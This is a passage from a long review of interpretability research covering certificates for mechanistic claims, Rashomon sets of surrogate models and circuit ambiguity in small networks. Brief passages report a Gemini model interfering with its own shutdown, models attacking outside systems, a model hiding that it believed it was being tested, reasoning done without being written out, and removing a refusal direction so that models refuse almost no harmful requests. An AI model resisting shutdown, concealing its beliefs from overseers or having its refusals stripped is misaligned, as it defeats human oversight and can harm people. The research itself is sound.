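A mechanistic realist would object that the network runs some definite algorithm, whatever anyone asks about it. The paper doesn't deny this, but replies that finding the algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, which is the problem of identifiability again. This is a good answer about method, though the realist can still say that one of the tied explanations is true and the others are false. The paper takes the pragmatic view that the appropriate description of a network depends on a person's purposes. But it adds that once someone has fixed the task, which surrogate is best depends on the network, not on the person's preferences.

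Ayonrinde and Jaburi would use simplicity and other explanatory virtues to choose among explanations that fit. The paper treats their criteria as legitimate restrictions on the class of surrogates but questions whether they are enough. In the network with two copying units, the competing explanations tie on these criteria, and Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and minimal.

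Some engineers would skip this testing and ask only whether an explanation helps them do something useful. The paper shares much of that outlook but points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives, like the brain activity that a scan appeared to show in a dead salmon. If a tool helps auditors find a planted flaw, they still need to know how often they would have found it by luck or with a meaningless tool.

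According to the paper, the framework isn't meant for exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, or for studies of what people understand when they read an explanation.

### What it costs to establish a claim

Someone who accepts all of this still has to know how much testing is enough. He and colleagues answer this for claims that some quantity describing a network's mechanism is greater than c. They define a certificate as a rule for deciding, at any point in an experiment, whether to stop and assert the claim, with a probability of at most α of ever asserting a false one.

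The cost depends on the rival that is hardest to rule out. Among all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, some produce data very like those of the real network. He and colleagues measure how much evidence an average trial gives against the closest of these, when the experimenter divides her trials among the permitted experiments in the best way. They call this the information distance, D\*. If D\* is zero, a certificate will assert the claim with probability at most α, however long the experiment runs. If D\* is positive, a certificate exists, and any that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

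ln(1/α) / D\* trials.

With α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300.

Suppose the auditor wants to establish that changing only the postcode would reverse fewer than 1% of the network's decisions, and suppose the true rate is zero. The closest rival is a network that would reverse exactly 1%. Each altered application that leaves the decision unchanged adds −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, to the evidence against this rival, so she needs about 300 of them. Her earlier sampling bound gives the same figure. If the true rate were 0.5%, D\* would fall to about 0.0015 and the minimum would rise to about 1,900.

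She can run this test only if the bank lets her submit altered applications. If she can only watch real ones, and postcode follows income exactly in all of them, her data will be the same whether the network ignores postcodes or relies on them. D\* is then zero, and she can't tell the two cases apart however many applications she sees. The theorem makes precise the objection that behavior doesn't determine the mechanism, and shows that the objection depends on which experiments someone is allowed to run.

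### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

He and colleagues chose integrated information, written φ, as a case because behavior doesn't determine it and they could compute it exactly in networks of four or five units. φ measures, roughly, how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would disappear if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. Integrated information theory identifies φ with consciousness. Scientists dispute whether that theory is science at all, and He and colleagues take no side.

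The first network is recurrent. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, with occasional errors. The second is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit after the first makes a noisy copy of the one before. An experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later. The two systems have exactly the same input–output probabilities, with the output matching the input about 58% of the time. But φ is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain, where nothing feeds back into the first unit.

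For any experiment that sets this input and reads the output at this delay, D\* is zero. But recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin of this kind at any chosen delay, but the match may fail at a different delay, so behavior at other delays may still distinguish the two.

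Looking inside a network helps only if the experimenter examines the right units. When He and colleagues left one of the four units unrecorded, networks with φ anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits produced the same one-step recordings. Longer experiments of the same kind could not narrow this range. In a related network with two hidden units, setting one of them by hand once distinguished mechanisms that recordings of any length could not tell apart. An auditor whose bank shows her most of a network's activations could be in the same position.

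### Surrogates that fit closely and still mislead

Even with full access, a surrogate can predict almost perfectly and still get the quantity of interest wrong, because of how researchers define some quantities. Suppose a traveler picks the route with the lowest price per mile and then reports its total price. One route costs $10.00 for 10 miles and another costs $30.03 for 30 miles, so she picks the first and reports $10.00. If the second route becomes four cents cheaper, she switches and reports $29.99. An estimate of each route's price could therefore be accurate to within a few cents and still put the price she reports off by about $20.

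φ is the total information destroyed by the cut that destroys the least information per severed connection. In one network, lowering the reliability of a single unit by an arbitrarily small amount reduces φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33.

He and colleagues fitted surrogate networks to data from interventions on random networks. With 262,144 observed transitions, the surrogates' predictions were within 0.00004 nats of perfect per transition (a nat is about 1.4 bits). Even so, the value of φ was off by more than 20% in 1% of the fits. These surrogates had the correct mathematical form and had learned from interventions, advantages the auditor's tree lacks. The other 99% were not that far off, and a quantity without φ's peculiar definition would have caused less trouble. But interpretability researchers routinely pick out one result, such as the most important factor, and report it. If income contributes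 slightly more than debt to a network's decisions, a surrogate with a tiny error may rank debt first.

The size of a circuit is another such quantity. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence was odd or even. They then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carried this information, counting a set if interchange interventions on it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, though all 30 networks were 100% accurate.

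These counts show that equal accuracy doesn't determine the circuit, but a difference of one component may mean very little. In a GPT-2 model, He and colleagues followed the best pair of attention heads, components that move information between words, over the second half of training. The pair's success rate started at 95.8%, fell to between 93.7% and 94.4%, then rose to 96.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank back to two, although the pair's success rate changed by less than three percentage points.

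### Auditing language models

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on naming a recipient, recalling a country's capital and answering a multiple-choice question. In the capitals task, for example, the researchers ran the model on a prompt about France and another about a different country, then copied the outputs of a few attention heads at the last word from the second run into the first. The swap succeeded if the model now preferred the second country's capital.

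The researchers used a search to find small candidate sets of heads, and a pilot study to estimate how often swapping them worked. They then wrote down claims such as "at most three heads are enough to succeed more than 90% of the time", along with how much testing they expected each one to need. They ran the certificates only after that, using a new prompt pair for every trial.

The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 trials for each. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range. Every certified set also passed a separate check on new prompts, although in five cases the margin was too small to rule out chance.

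The number of trials needed depended heavily on how close a claim was to being false. For capitals in one model, a pair of heads succeeded 97.4% of the time, and the researchers needed 132 trials to certify that it exceeded 90%. In a smaller model, the best set they tested succeeded 90.7% of the time, and certifying the same kind of claim took 14,093 trials. The formula gives minimums of about 71 and 11,000 trials for these two cases.

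All three failures involved the smallest model and a 98% threshold. The sets of heads that the researchers tested most succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, and 200,000 trials per claim were too few to establish such a small margin over the threshold. These claims may well be true, and the lack of a certificate is not evidence that they are false.

Proving that something exists usually takes much less work than proving that it doesn't. Finding one set of three heads that works proves that three are enough, but proving that two are not enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials per model. He et al. could therefore determine the exact size of the circuit at the 90% threshold in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task that they studied. For recalling capitals, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, and the smaller and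 larger models in the same family needed exactly three.

Researchers are usually much less careful. They often try many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report the best score. In a comparison on GPT-2 models by He et al., this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claims in 3,600 audits.

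He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot study already supported, so the figure of 220 out of 223 doesn't measure how often researchers' ideas about circuits are right. The prompts came from a few templates, and a model succeeded if it ranked one particular answer above another. In one model's multiple-choice task, the right answer ranked above the alternative on 98.3% of prompts but was the most likely next word on only 7%. The certified claims also identify only which heads carry the answer at the last word, not how the model computed it.

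He and colleagues also audited an earlier claim that a language model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations. In five models that refused 65% to 91% of such requests, they certified with at most 200 trials that removing some direction would make the model refuse fewer than one in ten. In a final check on 572 harmful requests, removing the certified direction cut the refusal rate to 1.4% or less in all five models. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so the result doesn't show whether the models went on to give useful help.

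### The pragmatic turn at the laboratories

The two largest interpretability efforts described in recent AI company statements have moved toward specific questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems; Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that the company has had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, and investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did.

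Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing ideas on a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few more readable features. They judged progress by how accurately the features reproduced the activations. A perfect score would have been wonderful, but they later concluded that they couldn't interpret a somewhat smaller error. They learned more by testing the prediction that detectors built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was largely false.

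The team had measured fidelity but hadn't stated a claim that the score could be used to test. Its remedy leaves room for understanding, since a proxy task can be a prediction that would fail if the researcher's explanation were wrong. It also doesn't require looking inside the model. When a Gemini model interfered with its own shutdown, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

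Proxy tasks have a problem similar to the auditor's. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, but miss real strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are an example of the pragmatic approach. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. The researchers still used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it pointed to cases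 where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They then checked these findings with independent methods, which is appropriate if a description is only a hypothesis.

Critics worry about what this approach leaves out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge work by both understanding and performance, performance takes priority, and that tools like these autoencoders may create the thoughts they are supposed to reveal. A reader of the DeepMind statement objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's ideas. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Its argument is about where one more researcher would do the most good, and it gives no reason to think that a full account of a network is impossible.

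### Who chooses the queries

A bank that wants its network to pass an audit has a reason to choose easy questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent anyone from choosing a task that favors their preferred explanation, and only requires them to disclose the choice. Disclosure lets a regulator notice that the bank never tested altered postcodes, but only if the regulator already suspects that postcodes matter. Registering claims before testing them, as He and colleagues did, stops people from choosing the question after seeing the answer, but doesn't ensure that the question is a good one.

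In the refusal audit, one small model refused only 6% of harmful requests before any intervention. After 120 trials, He and colleagues certified that it would refuse fewer than 10% with some direction removed. The claim is true, but the model already met that threshold with nothing removed, and they note that the result reveals little about this model. A reader who saw only the certificate would learn nothing useful about the mechanism.

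Many certified claims also don't automatically justify broad trust, because each certificate covers only a particular population of inputs and a particular list of experiments. If the bank retrains the network or starts lending in another country, the auditor has to test again. The combined risk of error is easier to control. If she wants a 95% guarantee that none of 20 certified claims is false, she can set α to 0.0025 for each, which only doubles the minimum number of trials per claim.

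She may also have stated the wrong claim. Suppose she certifies that changing the postcode would reverse fewer than 1% of decisions. The network might still infer where applicants live from the branch that received their application, and use this to treat people from one district worse. Her certificate would be correct, and the bank could truthfully cite it in its defense. She could add a claim about branches, and then one about employers, but she can only test possibilities someone has thought of.

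Once the auditor has stated a claim about postcodes, she can test it on the network without her tree. The tree is more useful before that point. If she extracted several surrogates and one split applicants by branch, she would have a reason to test branches next, even if she had no reason yet to believe the network used them.

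## How many different models predict equally well: Rashomon sets

An auditor who extracts several surrogates may find that they all match the network about equally well, although they use different features. Statisticians noticed the same thing long ago in models of ordinary data. Computer scientists can now list every small decision tree that performs nearly as well as the best one, and some lists contain a trillion trees.

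### Breiman's observation

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models predict about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but tell very different stories. Breiman (2001) imagined an analyst who has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them, so which variables seemed to matter depended on the equation chosen.

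He saw the effect in more flexible models too. Removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a very different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

The usual definition comes from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. For a class of models F, a measure of error L and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains

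all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + ε.

Their version also allows a benchmark other than the best model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. Other researchers make the tolerance relative and include every model whose error is at most, say, 5% higher than the lowest.

### Rival predictors and rival surrogates

Most research on Rashomon sets concerns models that predict outcomes in the world, such as whether a borrower will repay. The auditor's candidate models instead predict the decisions of one network. The two situations are easy to confuse because the definition of a Rashomon set fits both.

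If a bank has two equally accurate predictors, one that relies on income and one that relies on debts, it may deploy the fairer one, because neither is meant to describe the other. Rival surrogates, however, all describe the same network, which has a definite mechanism, so two that contradict each other can't both be right. An auditor who picked whichever surrogate made the network look fairest would be misrepresenting it.

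Breiman was thinking of a problem like the auditor's, since statisticians were using fitted equations to describe how nature had produced their data. But the bank's engineers can change one variable and rerun their network, which statisticians usually can't do with the natural process they study.

An auditor can also find a Rashomon set of surrogates, because a program that lists good trees needs only inputs and labels, and the network's decisions can serve as the labels. If two surrogates give different answers for an applicant, at least one of them must disagree with the network. So two surrogates that each disagree with the network on at most 1% of applicants can disagree with each other on at most 2%. High fidelity therefore limits how often surrogates can differ in their predictions, but they can still differ widely in the features they use.

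The sizes of published Rashomon sets may not carry over to models extracted from an AI. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) traces the Rashomon effect to noise in the data, such as when two borrowers with identical records behave differently. A loan network's decisions normally contain no such noise, but different surrogates for the network can still predict equally well because their inputs are correlated.

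### Two trees for one network

Suppose each applicant has a high or low income and lives in a rich or poor district. The network approves only people who have a high income and live in a rich district. One tree uses only income, and another uses only the district. The table gives their decisions and the number of applicants of each type in two groups of 1,000. Income and district have a correlation of 0.96 in the ordinary group and are unrelated in the other.

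| Income | District | Ordinary group | Unrelated group | Network | Income tree | District tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Rich | 490 | 250 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High | Poor | 10 | 250 | Refuse | **Approve** | Refuse |
| Low | Rich | 10 | 250 | Refuse | Refuse | **Approve** |
| Low | Poor | 490 | 250 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

In the ordinary group, each tree matches the network on 99% of applicants, and the trees agree with each other on 98%. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't show that one tree is more accurate, because they make mistakes at the same rate. In the unrelated group, each tree matches the network on only 75% of applicants, and the trees agree with each other on only half.

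An auditor who extracted the income tree would probably report that the network ignores where people live. But if she moved every applicant in the ordinary group to the other kind of district, the network would change its decision for 500 of the 1,000. A tree that uses both income and district would match the network perfectly. With a tolerance of 1%, all three trees belong to the Rashomon set.

### Listing every good tree

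Until recently, researchers could only sample from the Rashomon set of a class as complicated as decision trees. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that finds the whole set without checking every tree. It scores a tree by adding a penalty for each leaf to the error rate. The program builds trees in stages and tests each partial tree along the way. In the simplest version of the test, it counts no errors for the unfinished branches. If the score is still too high to qualify, the program discards the partial tree and every tree that extends it.

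One dataset, COMPAS, records whether criminal defendants went on to reoffend. With a small penalty for leaves, about 10¹² trees scored within 15% of the best. On a smaller benchmark called Monk2, the program found about 10⁸ good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and other common methods found around 20,000. Most of the trees these methods found weren't good enough to belong to the Rashomon set.

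*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that makes the listing up to 100 times faster. It also produces the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point and know that no better tree is missing. The program still requires yes-or-no features and becomes impractical for deep trees. No comparable program can list all the good neural networks for a task.

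These counts are higher than the number of different explanations, because the programs count two trees separately even if they test the same conditions in a different order and make the same prediction for everyone. An auditor would learn more from how much the good trees differ in the features they rely on.

### How much a feature's importance can vary

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a model's reliance on a feature as the change in its error when random draws replace the feature's values. In the ordinary group of applicants, randomizing income raises the income tree's disagreement with the network from 1% to 50%, a reliance of 49 percentage points, while randomizing the district has no effect. The district tree has the opposite pattern. The tree that uses both features has a reliance of 25 points on each.

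Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among the models in the Rashomon set. Every good model needs the feature if the lowest figure is large, and none does if the highest is small. For the three loan trees, the range is 0 to 49 points for both features, which does not answer the auditor's question about districts. The network's own reliance is 25 points on each feature, which an auditor can measure directly if they can submit altered applications.

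Xin and colleagues calculated exact ranges of feature importance for a survey about accepting a discount coupon for a bar. In all the good trees, the most important features were those recording how often a person went to bars. On COMPAS, features about earlier offenses were very important to some good trees. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) criticizes such ranges for giving only the possible values and no estimate of the importance itself.

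Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees it takes to get a stable estimate of which features matter most. They measured a feature's importance by how much the best trees got worse without it, and compared the results from the top 10,000 trees with those from smaller sets on 29 datasets. They scored the overlap between two lists of the five most important features, with 1 for identical lists. The list from the single best tree scored at least 0.8 on 19 datasets, and the list from the top 100 trees did so on 26. Full rankings were much less stable. The single best tree gave a ranking close to the one from 10,000 trees on only five datasets, and the top 100 trees did so on 17.

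Larger models disagree more about which features matter. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict what a car would do from a description of the objects around it. The study kept 100 models made of many small decision trees, all within 2% of the best one's performance, and 32 neural networks within 5% of the best. It ranked the input features for each model with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, agreement averaged 0.32 among the tree-based models and 0.07 among the neural networks. Counting only correct predictions raised these averages to 0.40 and 0.14.

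The researchers suggest that several features may be equally relevant in a driving scene, or that large networks have redundant ways to compute the same answer. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Müller and colleagues, in which models trained to give the same outputs on a dataset still had significantly different explanations.

### People whose prediction depends on the choice of model

Models that predict about equally well can also disagree about individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures this disagreement in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if an organization replaced its model with another good one. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other good model.

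The XOR pattern shows how discrepancy and ambiguity differ. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four input combinations right. With 25 people in each combination, four different classifiers reach this limit of 75% accuracy, and each is wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because every person is misclassified by one classifier and classified correctly by the other three.

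On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model would give a different prediction. A defendant in that 44% could reasonably object that the prediction depended on an arbitrary choice of model.

These figures would be alarming for surrogates, but they should be lower if fidelity is high. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error rate plus the tolerance. This limit is high for COMPAS because nobody can predict reoffending very accurately, and it is much lower for surrogates with high fidelity. Ambiguity could still be higher than discrepancy, since different surrogates may make mistakes about different people.

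### Trusting what the good models share

One response is to report the whole Rashomon set and believe only what all its members agree on. For predictions, this means declining to answer whenever good models conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that ambiguity is then the share of cases left unanswered, which would be 44% of the people in the COMPAS data on Marx and colleagues' figures. For explanations, it means treating a feature as important only if every good surrogate relies on it.

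This would have stopped the auditor from reporting that the network ignores districts, because the district tree contradicts that. But it would have worked only if she had the whole set, or at least a surrogate that relied on the district. A search that finds 488 trees out of 100 million could easily miss every tree that contradicts her conclusion.

Agreement among the good models is also weaker evidence when the class of models is narrow. If the auditor allowed only trees with one question, the good ones would be the income tree and the district tree. They agree that a single feature is enough to predict the network's decisions, but both are wrong about how it decides. Widening the class would add the correct tree, but it might also add so many others that the good models would have almost nothing in common.

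An auditor has to make a similar choice about the tolerance. Marx and colleagues recommend making it wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in use. The auditor could follow this rule by keeping every surrogate that her sample is too small to rule out.

### Choosing the simplest

Rudin is more optimistic about the abundance of good models, arguing that if many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. She is replying to Breiman, who believed that accuracy usually requires complexity and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and forests of many trees an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability.

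She argues that noisy outcomes make complicated models generalize worse, which pushes researchers toward simpler classes of models, where more models predict almost equally well. If the Rashomon set is large enough, it contains neighborhoods of similar functions, and a simple function can usually approximate at least one function in each neighborhood. She thinks Breiman underestimated trees because the software of his time built them one question at a time and couldn't search for the best tree overall.

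Experience with credit scoring supports Rudin. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at Fair Isaac, reported in a comment on Breiman's paper that all his models with 27 to 36 applicant characteristics performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman considered this case an exception, while Rudin considers it normal for noisy tabular data.

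This is a good argument for the bank to replace its network with a simple model, but it doesn't show that a simple surrogate describes the network the bank already has. Rudin limits her claim to noisy outcomes and accepts that complex networks are much better at tasks such as recognizing images, where the right answer is fixed. Predicting a network's own decisions is more like recognizing images in this respect.

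Preferring simplicity can also select the wrong surrogate. In the loan example, the income tree has two leaves and an error of 0.01, and the correct tree has three leaves and no error. If each leaf adds a penalty λ to the error, the income tree scores better whenever λ is above 0.01. Arslan and colleagues used penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 in their timing tests, so an auditor could select either tree with an ordinary penalty.

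### Testing explanations across the set

A collection of good models can also help researchers test explanation methods, because an explanation has implications they can check. If it ranks one feature above another, for instance, changing the first should affect the prediction more. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing, and they use it when they don't know a program's correct output in advance.

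Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict red wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wines. They explained 50 predictions per model with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear surrogate around a single input. The table shows how often the explanations failed each of five tests.

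| What should happen | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature affects the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
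| Features ranked as irrelevant have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features affect the prediction in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were fairly good at identifying an important feature but much worse at estimating how important it was. When two models had different top features, the models usually didn't respond differently in a way that matched. Such cases made up at most 12% of comparisons, but they suggest that some disagreement between explanations comes from the explanation method. The driving study also used SHAP, so its low agreement scores may partly reflect SHAP rather than the models.

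Agreement can also be misleading. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly all the wine models, even though they came from two different families. The tests couldn't determine whether that feature really was the most important in every model or LIME failed to show real differences between them.

The auditor could use the fourth test on her trees. The income tree implies that the district is irrelevant, so changing only an applicant's district should not change the network's decision. In the ordinary group, changing the district would change half the decisions, so she could reject the tree. However, tests that change only the input don't reveal the steps a network uses. Changing one feature at a time can also produce unrealistic inputs, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge.

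### Training a model that explains itself

A developer can avoid extracting a surrogate by building the explanation into the network from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts, such as sports or state elections, and labeled the training text with them. They then added a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The score for each possible next piece of text is an exact sum:

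score = contributions of listed concepts + contributions of unlisted concepts + remainder.

The model learns the unlisted concepts without labels. Two training runs would produce different weights, but because the list stays the same, both models would explain their outputs in the same vocabulary. Madsen and colleagues propose this as a way to constrain the Rashomon set before training, so that explanations depend less on which good model a run happens to produce.

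To find out how much the concepts reduced performance, they trained language models with and without the extra layer across a range of computing power spanning a factor of about 1,000. The loss was small and didn't grow with scale, and all four of their measures of interpretability improved with more computing power.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't show that interpretability made Steerling worse. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models.

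The listed and unlisted concepts together accounted for about 89% of the size of the final model's output scores. This doesn't mean that people can understand 89% of each output, because the figure includes the unlisted concepts. Another language model rated how well the listed concepts matched their labels, with an average of 3.8 out of 5. Instruction training increased the overlap between the listed and unlisted concepts, which makes their contributions harder to separate.

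Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The new layer shows how concepts affect the output, but an opaque network still determines which concepts are active. They also warn that a concept can encode information that its label doesn't describe. A variable labeled "sports", for example, might also encode gender. In a loan model built this way, a variable labeled "income" could also encode an applicant's postcode, and an auditor who relied on the label would miss it.

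## Whether more data or interventions single out one explanation in small networks

The programs that list every good decision tree compare the trees only by their outputs. Researchers have studied networks with about ten neurons to find out whether looking inside a network would show which explanation is right. In a network that small, they can list and test every circuit and count how many pass. A search in a large network usually returns one circuit, and nobody knows how many equally good ones it missed.

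A single example in a tiny network is enough to show that a test can fail to pick out one explanation, even under ideal conditions. But we can't infer from it how common this ambiguity is in large networks.

### Two exhaustive searches

Méloux and colleagues trained a small network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network has 18 connections, so there are only 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep. The team then looked for explanations in two ways that mirror how researchers study large networks.

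The first approach was to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and called it perfect if it made no errors on the XOR test data. They then went through each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates, such as AND, that could describe each neuron. They accepted a gate if it fitted the neuron's activations and the gates already chosen for the neurons feeding into it. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

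The other way was to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. The team started from a formula for XOR and searched for neurons that could carry its intermediate values. A mapping was perfect if every swap had exactly the effect the formula predicted. To avoid counting a mapping again when another one includes it, the team counted only what they call minimal mappings. They tried two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

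Perfect scores were therefore not enough to identify the algorithm or its location. This problem differs from the one with unrestricted alignment maps, because the maps here assign each variable to particular neurons and don't rely on a trained translator.

### Why there are so many

A second XOR network of the same shape shows where such large numbers come from. It had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. In one of the circuits, a neuron in the first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. Reading this neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a cutoff, which can fall on either side of the middle activation level.

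| Inputs that are on | Neuron's activation | Reading with a cutoff of 0.321 | Reading with a cutoff of −0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | Between the cutoffs | 0 | 1 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the higher cutoff, the neuron counts as on when neither input is on, and with the lower one, it counts as on when the inputs aren't both on. A neighboring neuron has the same pattern. In half of the circuit's 24 valid interpretations, the first neuron means "neither" and its neighbor means "not both", and in the other half the meanings are swapped.

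The neuron seems to do something closer to counting the inputs that are on, and perhaps neither reading is right. A search limited to yes-or-no gates can't find a counting explanation, so some of the ambiguity may come from the candidates the team allowed rather than from the network.

Interventions narrowed the choice much further. The team tested all 56 of their XOR formulas on this same network and found perfect mappings for only four, with 12 mappings in total. All four combine "at least one input is on" with "both are on", as the exclusion version of XOR does. The swaps therefore ruled out the two-case version, which checks for each input being on alone, while outputs could not distinguish it from the exclusion version.

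The four survivors are also less different than the count suggests. Two of them are

NOT (a AND b) AND (a OR b)

NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b))

These are the same statement with the negations moved, and their mappings use the same neurons. The ambiguity that remained after the swaps was mostly about location, because either of two neurons could carry "a OR b".

Across many networks of this size, the team found an average of about 107,000 circuit interpretations per network, but only 2.7 algorithms and 9.9 mappings. The two searches cover different candidates, so the ratio between their counts doesn't measure how much interventions help. Still, far fewer candidates remain when an explanation has to predict the effects of swaps than when it only has to fit the activations.

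### Larger networks, more tasks and noisier training

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit figures are undercounts because the team searched only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's parts. They limited the search because the 40 connections in a network with five neurons per layer have over a trillion possible subsets.

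Adding tasks had the opposite effect. The team trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. The team had expected networks with more tasks to use their neurons more efficiently, with fewer to spare for each task. Language models perform many tasks, so this is some reason to think they might be less ambiguous than their size alone would suggest.

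Training on noisy inputs raised the average total number of valid interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The networks had fewer perfect circuits, 28.6 on average instead of 52.3, but each circuit had more interpretations. The number of perfect mappings hardly changed. Training for longer, until the error was extremely small, modestly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of mappings for each algorithm.

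The team couldn't search a realistic network exhaustively, so they looked for a counterexample. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with two wide hidden layers followed by three layers of three neurons. They searched only the narrow last part and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

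### Following the survivors through harder tests

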